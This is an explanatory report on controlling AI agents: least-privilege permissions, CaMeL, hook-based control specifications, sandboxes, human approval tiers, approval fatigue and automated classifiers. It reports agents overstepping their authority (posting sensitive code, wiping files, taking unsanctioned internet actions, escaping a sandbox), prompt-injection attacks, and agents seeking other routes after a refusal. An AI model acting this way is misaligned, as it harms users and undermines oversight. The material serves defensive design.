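In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand issued guidance that, according to *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026), advises organisations to treat agents as distinct principals, which means giving each agent its own identity. A firm can do this and still limit the assistant to what the manager is permitted to do. It can give the assistant its own account, allow only actions that both that account and the manager's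 account permit, and log which agent acted for whom.

An agent's access to tools can also be limited in time. *PRISM* (2026) describes the mainstream practice as granting authorisation once per session and showing the model every tool on the connected servers. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools a model can see as its standing authority, and proposes showing it high-risk tools only when the task requires them and someone has authorised their use.

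Credentials can follow the same principle. The AI Exchange recommends short-lived tokens that work for one task and stop working when the task ends, times out or is cancelled. A forgotten token, such as the one the agent found at PocketOS, would probably have expired before anything could misuse it. An agent could still do damage before a short-lived token expires, since the deletion at PocketOS took seconds.

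Someone still has to decide which permissions each task needs. A developer can set them in advance for a fixed role, such as reviewing code. For an agent that takes all kinds of requests, the AI Exchange suggests having software, usually a language model, work out the permissions from the user's prompt. This is more flexible, but the limit again depends on a model's judgement. For example, if the model interpreted "clear out the Hendry folder" as a request to delete the files, it would grant permission to delete them.

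Separating the two jobs still helps, because a crafted email can't influence the model that sets permissions if that model reads only the manager's request. *Progent* (2025) combines fixed rules, which always allow common read-only tools that aren't sensitive, with rules that a language model writes for each task and updates as the agent works. If an update takes account of an email the agent has just read, an attacker may be able to influence the new rule.

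### After the agent reads untrusted text

The AI Exchange recommends automatically narrowing an agent's permissions once it has read text from an untrusted source. The agent would lose access to tools that write data, read sensitive data or send anything out. Reading sensitive data can trigger a similar restriction. Microsoft gives the example of a token for the chat service Slack, which is safe to use for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. An ordinary permission check would allow the agent to post in both cases, because the token and the channel are the same.

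This works well for an agent that reads web pages and then writes a report, but badly for the email assistant, which reads untrusted text as soon as it opens the first message from outside the firm. If it then lost the ability to move messages, it couldn't sort anything. The firm would have to let it keep that ability and accept that a crafted email might make it misfile some mail.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues that avoids this conflict for some tasks by using two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan from it. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A special interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

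Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send Priya the premium figure from the auditor's latest email. The privileged model plans to find the email, extract the figure and send it to Priya. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may well repeat the instruction, but it has no tool to carry it out, and the plan has no step for forwarding the inbox. The attacker could still put a false figure in the email, and CaMeL would send it to Priya as planned. The privileged model could also misunderstand an honest request and produce the wrong plan.

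The privileged model writes its plan before any data has been read, so it needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that developers had to add this information to every tool description to get reasonable performance. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. Tasks whose steps depend on what an email says are a more basic difficulty, because an instruction such as "Do whatever the auditor asks" gives the privileged model almost nothing to plan with.

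### Sub-agents and session totals

An agent that delegates part of its work to another agent should pass on only some of its permissions. For example, an assistant that handles the manager's mail might ask a second agent to summarise a long message. The second agent needs the text of that message but no tools. The AI Exchange recommends that delegation should never widen permissions, and that code outside the model should handle it because a model can't do so reliably. It notes that the agent framework LangChain supports giving sub-agents fewer tools, but has no built-in way to pass them narrowly limited credentials during a run.

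When agents pass work along a chain, the AI Exchange recommends signed tokens that record who delegated what to whom, for which task and until when. A policy engine should check the whole chain so that no agent has to rely on the previous agent's claim of authority. The system should also check what the agents' combined rights allow. For example, a sub-agent that can read salaries and another that can send email can leak the salaries together, even though each may be harmless alone.

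A limit on each action does not cap the total over a session. Suppose a customer service agent may refund up to $50 without approval. Forty refunds of $49 in one conversation would cost $1,960, and a rule that checks each call separately would allow all of them. With a session limit of $200, the policy engine would allow four refunds ($196) and refuse the fifth. To apply this limit, the engine needs a reliable running total kept outside the model. The limit also has to cover refunds made by sub-agents, or the agent could split the forty refunds among ten sub-agents, each of which would stay under $200.

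Information is harder to add up than refunds. A clerk's assistant might look up one customer's address, then another's date of birth, and so on until it has assembled a list that nobody would have allowed it to export. It isn't obvious what total a policy should count to prevent this. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such accumulated effects as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorisation, along with enforcement at the moment of each call.

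### Why a prompt or training is not an enforced limit

Writing "never delete anything without asking" in the assistant's instructions is much less work than enforcing the rule with a policy engine, but it is less reliable. Microsoft explains that an instruction in a prompt is part of the same stream of text as the user's messages, documents, tool results and possibly an attacker's words. All of this text influences the model's next request. A policy engine compares the name of the tool with a list, which the wording of an email can't change.

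Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how well agents keep to limits that are stated but not enforced. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. In one, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The researchers deliberately left such actions possible and made sure that every task could be completed without them.

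They ran each task with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Agents also overstepped about as often when the result would cause direct harm as when it wouldn't.

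In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the kind of pressure on the agent, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6%). Defences designed only to spot attacks would miss the more common kind of overstepping in these pairs.

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a user can expect an overstep in one of every five delegated tasks is too strong, because they built their test tasks from cases where agents had already failed and added pressures that make failure more likely. The rate for everyday work is probably much lower. However, they counted only the oversteps they had defined beforehand for each task, so they may have missed others in the same runs.

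Attacks can succeed far more often than 17.6% of the time. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 500 cases each, with carefully crafted instructions planted in every case. On average, 90.55% of the attacks succeeded when agents chose each step as they went, and 79.05% when they planned first. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, apparently because they are better at following complicated instructions. The study used older models, including GPT-5, and newer ones may resist attacks better.

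Developers can also prompt or train a model to restrain itself. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tried a prompt that told agents to prefer tools with the fewest permissions and to try other tools at the same permission level before moving to a higher one. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to finish tasks with no more authority than the tasks require. The AI Exchange acknowledges that training has one advantage over written policy, which is that a model can learn complicated boundaries from many examples, including boundaries that nobody could write down as rules.

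Training can also greatly reduce how often a model oversteps, as the fall from 48% to 0% in OpenAI's scope test suggests. But a trained model may still make a forbidden request, which an enforced limit would block. The AI Exchange calls alignment a probabilistic control and says that high-risk uses must combine it with deterministic controls outside the model. A firm can test an enforced limit by sending the forbidden request itself and checking whether the server refuses. If it does, it will keep refusing that request unless someone changes the configuration, whereas a model that behaved well in a test may not do so again.

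### Two specifications called ACS

Many agent programs already let outside code intervene before an action through a hook, a point at which the program pauses and calls code that someone else supplied. The newsletter Resilient Cyber lists Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the coding agents that have adopted hooks for security. Google's *Hooks* documentation describes scripts that run before an agent executes code in its remote sandbox. GitHub's *Hooks reference* describes policy hooks that apply to a whole machine and keep running when a setting disables other hooks, so a developer in a hurry can't use that setting to switch off the check.

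Each product has its own rule format, so a firm with three kinds of agent has to write each rule three times. Two specifications from mid-2026 are meant to solve this, and both use the initials ACS.

The Agent Control Standard, made public on 27 May 2026, defines messages between an agent and a separate program called a guardian. When the agent reaches a hook, its host sends the guardian a description of what is about to happen, and the guardian replies. Fogel (2026) explains in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that the standard fixes this interface and leaves the implementation to each security vendor. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is one of those vendors and helped found the project. The launch announcement names two people from the security company Zenity as coordinators, and the project is now part of OWASP's GenAI Security Project, according to OWASP's *Agent Control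 Standard (ACS)* page.

Version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard has 16 hooks for events such as the start of a session, a tool call, a write to memory and the launch of a sub-agent. A basic implementation needs only six. The guardian can allow an action, deny it, modify it, ask for confirmation or defer the decision. Optional features include a live inventory of the agent's components and a record of where each piece of data came from. Designs such as CaMeL need this record.

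The standard doesn't prescribe a language for policies. A sample in OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, a closely related document with much of the same wording, shows what a guardian might do. In the sample, an agent queries a database for every detail of every customer. The guardian changes the query to return only names and identifiers, for at most 100 customers, and gives a reason for the change.

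Microsoft introduced its Agent Control Specification on 2 June 2026, a date Enterprise DNA (2026) takes from a TechCrunch report. The specification has eight checkpoints, including one before each tool call and one after. A file called a manifest lists the tools, the checkpoints and the policy for each checkpoint. The policies are usually written in Rego or Cedar, two existing languages for access rules.

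In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the organisation. The manifest attaches one Rego policy to the checkpoint before tool calls and marks the "send_email" tool as internal. The policy reads the recipient's address from the request and denies the request if the address is external. The manifest and policy files produce the same decision whether developers use Python or Node.js. *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* explains that the specification's software only makes the decision, and the program that hosts the agent must enforce it.

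| | Agent Control Standard | Microsoft's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 16 hooks, six of them in the minimum set | Eight |
| Possible decisions | Allow, deny, modify, ask, defer | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform |
| Form of the policy | Whatever the guardian uses | Rego, Cedar or the host's own code, listed in a manifest |
| Earlier steps in the session | A tamper-evident session record | The host supplies them with each request |
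| Default if the check fails | Proceed and record it (as of June 2026) | Deny |

The fourth row affects session totals. Microsoft's software keeps no memory between requests, so a policy that limits refunds to $200 works only if the host passes on the total so far. A host that leaves out the total could allow all forty refunds.

The last row is a choice between safety and keeping work going. The Agent Control Standard's default comes from *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026), a project contributor's proposal for connecting three products to a guardian. If the guardian crashes, the agent keeps running without checks unless the firm has chosen otherwise. This avoids a stoppage, but the AI Exchange recommends the opposite, and a firm whose agents can delete things should probably follow that advice.

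Hooks are widely used, but the shared formats for them are still at an early stage, and both projects are young. In June 2026, a reviewer of bar-capsule's code found that its messages didn't match the standard's format, and that two of the three connections let an action proceed if they didn't recognise the guardian's answer. The project then changed both. The tests had missed the format mismatch because the sample guardian expected the same wrong format. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is in public preview, and details may change before general release. KPMG and the network security company Aviatrix describe using it in a private preview, and IBM also mentions experience with it, but their statements are endorsements and contain no measurements.

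Whichever specification a firm chooses, checking a tool call after it runs is weaker than checking it before, because a later check can keep the result from reaching the model but can't undo what the call did, such as deleting a file.

### Sandboxes and the ATLAS mitigations

Code is the hardest thing to check against a policy. A policy engine can check the recipient of an email, but it can't easily determine what a 200-line program will do. A sandbox limits the damage a program can do, even if no one has worked out what the program does. It is an isolated environment where the agent's code runs, with no access to the network or the rest of the computer except what a developer has allowed.

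The AI Exchange suggests three ways to restrict agents that run code. Developers can limit agents to a short list of permitted operations instead of letting them run any code, delete dangerous commands from the environment, or block the environment's access to parts of the network. In August 2026, Claude accidentally wiped a developer's home directory. A sandbox containing only a copy of the project would have protected the developer's other files.

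A sandbox can fail because something breaks out of it, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face, or because someone leaves a connection open by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's hacking tests. It can also work as designed and still allow harm. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public project. The agents did not need to leave the sandbox to do this, because it allowed internet access. Bhushan concludes that the agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise.

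MITRE ATLAS, the knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, divides permissions into three mitigations, which the AI Exchange lists as references for least privilege:

- *Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration* (AML.M0026) concerns agents with more access than an ordinary user, such as a claims agent that serves a whole department.
- *Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration* (AML.M0027) concerns agents that act for one person, such as the manager's email assistant.
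- *AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration* (AML.M0028) concerns the tools themselves, such as the mailbox component that came with a delete function.

The division is a reminder to check both the agent and its tools. The insurance firm could limit the assistant's account and still have a tool that logs in to the mail server with an administrator's password.

### Measured effects on harm and on task completion

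Most experiments on permission controls measure resistance to prompt injection. A common test is *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while performing tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. This is good evidence that separating planning from untrusted text protects against prompt injection. It is much weaker evidence that the separation prevents an agent's own mistakes, since CaMeL would treat a plan based on a misunderstanding like any other plan.

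*PRISM* more directly addresses how much access an agent needs. It counts a tool as necessary if removing it lowers the chance of completing a task. Testing every combination of tools would take too long, so it tests some and trains a model that predicts the rest with 88.7% accuracy. It then groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a reduced set of permissions.

The restrictions cut the permissions per role by 78.3%. The restricted agents completed 78.2% of tasks, and the blast radius, the extent of the damage a hijacked agent could do, fell from 100% with full access to 15.9%. Judging how the restrictions affected task completion requires the completion rate for the same agents with every tool. Since full access counts as 100%, the blast radius appears to measure potential damage rather than how often accidents happened.

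The 11.3% of predictions that were wrong could be too permissive or too restrictive. If the insurance firm used such a system, the system might leave the email assistant with a delete function it didn't need, or remove the move function it needed. The manager would complain about the missing function within minutes, but nobody would notice the unneeded one until an accident. A firm that adjusts permissions only in response to complaints will therefore tend to widen them over time.

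### Harm inside the permissions, and work that limits block

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions, which is the main objection to relying on them. For example, an assistant with permission to move mail can file a contract where nobody will look for it, and an agent that may issue refunds can refund the wrong customer. The AI Exchange acknowledges that authorisation rules define "what is permitted, not what is wise". It adds that the sequences of actions an agent might come up with are hard to list fully in advance.

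The objection is right that permissions aren't enough, but that isn't a reason to avoid using them. A misfiled contract is still in the mailbox, so the firm can recover it. The fewer actions the agent is permitted to take, the fewer kinds of mistake the firm has to catch in other ways.

Tight limits also interrupt useful work, and each check adds a short delay. If a policy wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate tool calls, and the refusals are independent, about 18% of tasks that take a typical 20 calls will run into at least one refusal (1 − 0.99^20). At 0.1% per call, the share falls to about 2%. Even a low error rate per call can therefore annoy users, who may then ask for an agent with full access.

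The AI Exchange describes two extremes. A firm can have one general agent with every permission, which is easy to set up, or many agents that each have exactly the permissions for one kind of task. The second option takes more work, and tasks fail when an agent lacks a permission it needs. The AI Exchange recommends at least using separate agents for permissions that could have severe effects, such as running commands. The insurance firm might have one agent that reads and files mail, another that drafts replies, and a third that can run code but can't access any mailbox.

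This makes the user responsible for choosing the right agent, and a busy manager may choose the most powerful one every time. Where that is likely, the AI Exchange recommends setting permissions automatically from the user's intent, which again relies on software to interpret the request correctly. Its advice is firmest where manipulation is probable and the effects could be severe. Writing a policy may not be worth the effort for an assistant that suggests names for meeting rooms.

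A task may still require actions that would do serious damage if they were wrong, such as paying a large claim. Always refusing these actions would stop the agent from completing the task, but they are too risky to allow automatically. Both ACS specifications therefore include a decision that passes the request to someone who can judge it, called "ask" in one and "escalate" in the other.

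## Asking a person to approve an action

The insurance firm might let a claims agent settle small claims by itself but require a manager's approval for a payment of $48,000 to a builder. Approval works only if the manager reads the request, understands it and is willing to refuse. In recent experiments, people often approved requests they should have refused.

### Four tiers of oversight

OWASP's AI Exchange recommends that developers sort an agent's actions into four tiers by risk before they deploy it. The examples here are invented.

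| Tier | What happens | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous execution | The agent acts without asking | Looks up a policy |
| Soft confirmation | The system announces the action, and the user can cancel it | Files a letter in a customer's folder |
| Hard confirmation | Nothing happens until a person has seen the context and approved | Pays $48,000 to a builder |
| Mandatory human initiation | The agent cannot start the action unless a person triggers it | Cancels a customer's policy |

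Soft confirmation lets an action go ahead unless the user objects, even if the user is away, so this tier suits actions that someone can reverse later. Under hard confirmation, the agent can keep asking until someone gives in. Mandatory human initiation prevents this because the agent can't ask for approval.

An action's type is a poor guide to its tier, since deleting a draft and deleting a signed contract are both deletions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. The AI Exchange also warns that a team under pressure may start approving "low-risk" changes automatically, and that these may later include high-impact ones.

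The AI Exchange recommends enforcing approval outside the model, so that the agent cannot continue without it. An instruction to wait for approval can get lost, as it did with Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent. According to OWASP's entry on excessive agency, developers can build the approval step into the agent's tool or into the system behind it. For example, a firm's payment system could hold every payment above $10,000 for approval, whichever agent or employee requested it.

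### One approval, from request to payment

Suppose the claims agent proposes to pay a builder $48,000 for storm repairs. The system first does a dry run, which works out what the request would change without changing anything. The dry run shows that the payment is $8,000 more than the firm had set aside for the claim, and that the builder's bank details changed yesterday.

For high-impact tools, the AI Exchange recommends a dry run where one is available. It also recommends having a model from a different family compare the request with what the user asked for, and having ordinary code check the amount against fixed limits. Some actions should go to a person even if they pass all these checks.

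A dry run has to be harmless itself. The database accident of July 2026 began with a comparison command that normally changes nothing. OWASP's agentic list recommends blocking all network calls and state changes during a preview.

The claims manager then sees the requested action, the agent's reason for it, relevant earlier actions in the session, the estimated impact and whether the action is reversible. The impact matters because a reviewer may learn very little from a command alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files. One prompt was for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

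If the manager approves, the system creates a token that contains the manager's identity, the exact details of the payment and an expiry time. The payment system compares the token with the request it receives. If the agent swaps two digits and requests $84,000, or sends the money to a different account, the payment fails. The approval needs an expiry time because the customer might withdraw the claim overnight. For the riskiest actions, the AI Exchange also recommends a minimum delay between approval and execution.

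It recommends several approvers from different roles for critical actions, chosen by a policy and not by the agent. If the claims manager and a finance officer each independently miss 40% of bad payments, both will miss 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). The true figure would probably be higher, because the finance officer may assume the manager has checked the payment, and both may be reading the same misleading summary.

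*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers who have the expertise to judge the output and don't benefit from approving it. A manager whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly would be a poor choice.

### When the agent describes its own action

The agent writes part of what the manager reads. If the agent misread the surveyor's report, its reason for the payment will probably repeat the mistake in fluent prose. A manager who accepts that reason is overrelying on the model, as the analyst did with the 14.2% figure, and approves the kind of error the approval step was meant to catch.

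The ninth entry in OWASP's agentic list, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers this problem. Sotiropoulos and colleagues summarise it as "confident, polished explanations" that misled people into approving harmful actions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* focuses its definition on abuse of a user's trust, but people can also approve harmful actions when no one is abusing their trust. Velida built a chatbot to answer questions about his own health data, and argues in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* that unintentional over-trust is the bigger risk for agents of that kind.

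Velida quotes nine measures that OWASP recommends for this entry. Six affect what a reviewer sees or does:

- approval in several steps for risky actions
- previews that can't change anything
- cues such as "low certainty" or "unverified source"
- verifiable details of where a recommendation came from
- visual markers for risky requests, without persuasive language
- a plain-language summary of the risk that the model did not write, with a way to report suspicious behaviour

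The other three are tamper-proof logs, monitoring for risky patterns, and alerts when an agent departs from its approved workflow. Velida's chatbot already has some of the nine, including tools that can only read data, but he doesn't measure their effect.

OWASP's two guides treat the agent's own reasons for an action differently. The AI Exchange recommends showing them to reviewers, without any urgent wording the agent has added, while the agentic list recommends risk summaries that don't come from the model. The firm could do both by showing the agent's reason separately from facts that ordinary code has collected, such as the amount and the new bank details. The reason may still be useful, since it could contain a mistake the reviewer can spot.

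People rarely notice when an agent misleads them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents they had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé made a recruitment agent favour a candidate. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. The attacks were designed to be hard to spot, so people may notice accidental errors more often.

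Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often increased trust in the agent, because participants took them as a sign of transparency. They conclude that a warning should interrupt the work and be easy to check. For the $48,000 payment, the system could stop the manager at the changed bank details and show the old and new account numbers side by side, whereas a red border around the request would neither interrupt the manager nor make the change easier to check.

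A better display of an agent's work may not be enough for people to catch its errors. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in a log of an agent's steps. A new design that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

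### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many requests that were nearly all harmless. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users could approve requests this often even if they reviewed each one carefully. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than single commands. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which has little to do with safety.

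An experiment reported in the same Anthropic article gives stronger evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

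Fatigue can explain the fall in detection from 17% to 5%, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. On these figures, sending people fewer prompts would still leave most dangerous commands undetected. However, the testers had no code of their own at risk, and developers may be more careful with their own projects.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved automatic approval. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

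Reviewers may not realise that their attention has slipped. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of how 12 people used AI in everyday life. The participants could describe overseeing an agent less closely, but often didn't notice when they were doing it, so asking reviewers whether they are paying attention is a poor test.

The AI Exchange suggests limiting how many approvals a session can contain and flagging sessions with unusually high approval rates. But if the normal rate is 97%, a session with every request approved will hardly stand out. The AI Exchange also recommends testing reviewers with sequences of requests designed to tire them. The insurance firm could plant a few harmless fake payments that a careful manager should refuse, and count how many are approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests moving reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue.

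### Sorting requests by risk

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in a response to a US government consultation, recommended referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and five are harmful. A reviewer who sees all of them catches 60% of the harmful ones, so two pass. Now suppose software sorts the requests by risk and sends 50 to the reviewer, including four of the harmful ones. With more time for each, the reviewer catches 95% of those four, so 0.2 pass on average. The fifth harmful request passes without review, so an average of 1.2 pass in total, and the reviewer checks a twentieth as many requests.

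The result depends on how many harmful requests reach the reviewer and how many of those the reviewer catches.

| Harmful requests sent to the reviewer | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 95% | 0.25 |
| 4 of 5 | 95% | 1.2 |
| 3 of 5 | 95% | 2.15 |
| 4 of 5 | 60% | 2.6 |

Sorting requests before review catches more harmful ones than reviewing everything only if the share of harmful requests that sorting finds, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches, is more than 60%. If careful review catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives, sorting has to find more than 63% of all harmful requests.

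Anthropic's tester study suggests that 95% may be far too high. If a reviewer of 50 sorted requests caught only 17% of harmful ones, as testers did early in a session, the reviewer would stop an average of 0.68 of the four in that group. A reviewer who saw all 1,000 requests and caught 13.6% of the five harmful ones would also stop an average of 0.68. Sorting would then save 950 reviews without stopping any more harmful requests.

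Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of deciding what an agent may do. The experiment offers only weak evidence on whether people review each request more carefully when they see fewer, because it wasn't designed to isolate that effect. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

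Participants who had to review all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group spent more time on each request (about 12 seconds, compared with 8) but blocked only 53.9% of the seven. With 44 people in this group and 34 in the other, the difference in blocking rates could easily be due to chance. Eighteen requests are also too few to tire most people, so the experiment doesn't show how this sorting would affect someone who faces hundreds.

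People in a third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. Some approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but could be useful.

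Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer checked all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which no human study has yet confirmed.

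The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful request among harmless ones. With 50 harmless requests as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time under a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, but never under one that escalated 26%.

Sorting actions by risk is difficult partly because people may disagree about what is risky. Turan had an AI model label 125 actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. It labeled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role.

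### Automated approval and its errors

With automated approval, software decides whether to approve an action. Anthropic introduced it in Claude Code as "auto mode" on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and began making it the default on several plans in August.

Fixed rules allow actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A separate model, called a classifier, assesses most other actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier was worse at catching oversteps when Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool results. Human reviewers usually see the agent's explanations.

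If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The limit is useful because agents tend to look for another route after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out.

Anthropic has published several measurements of the classifier's errors.

| Test | Classifier's errors |
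|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | Missed 11% (testers missed 86.4%) |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | Missed 7% after improvements, down from 12% |

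In the example with 1,000 requests, a classifier with a 17% miss rate would let through an average of 0.85 of the five harmful requests and block about four harmless ones, without any human review. The 17% estimate is based on only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. In a test by Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without it.

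All these figures come from a company that sells the product and benefits when customers can leave agents running longer. Even so, the difference in the tester study is too large to dismiss. Testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### What a human reviewer adds

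The best argument for human approval is that people may have information that the software lacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows whether they meant to allow that. Similarly, the claims manager may have spoken to the builder that morning and know why the bank details changed.

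Accountability is another reason to require a person's approval. The AI Exchange assigns it to human oversight, and a customer whose claim has gone wrong will want an answer from someone with the authority to correct it. But a named approver who lacks the time or knowledge to judge the payment gives the firm someone to blame without making the mistake less likely. The AI Exchange warns that people who don't actively take part in a task lose their understanding of it, and that "a badly informed 'go ahead' is easy to pick".

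The objection that approval becomes a formality is well supported for streams of routine prompts, such as a coding agent's commands. It is less certain when a reviewer who knows the claims approves a few large payments a day with the help of a dry run, because none of these experiments tested that arrangement. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The insurance firm could therefore leave routine actions to automated checks and have the manager review only large payments, provided it measures how many bad payments the manager catches.

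### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and certain AI used in regulated products. In life and health insurance, the category covers systems that assess risks or set prices for individuals. An assistant that sorts a manager's email would not normally count as high-risk.

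Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide to ignore or reverse that output, and interrupt the system. Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

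These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

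Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities. The article also does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Its requirement on automation bias may do little if it leads only to a training slide, since people in *Looks Fine to Me* often failed to notice their own lapses. An insurer that sets health premiums with AI would learn more by giving its reviewers some deliberately wrong prices and counting how many they correct.

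## Monitoring, limits on speed, and recovery

If the email assistant starts deleting contracts, its permissions and approval steps have already failed to stop it. The damage then depends on how fast the assistant works, how soon someone notices, and whether the firm can recover the contracts. OWASP lists logging and rate limits as ways to reduce the damage from excessive agency rather than prevent it. Rate limits also make logging more useful, because slowing the agent gives people more time to notice what it is doing.

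### What an action log has to record

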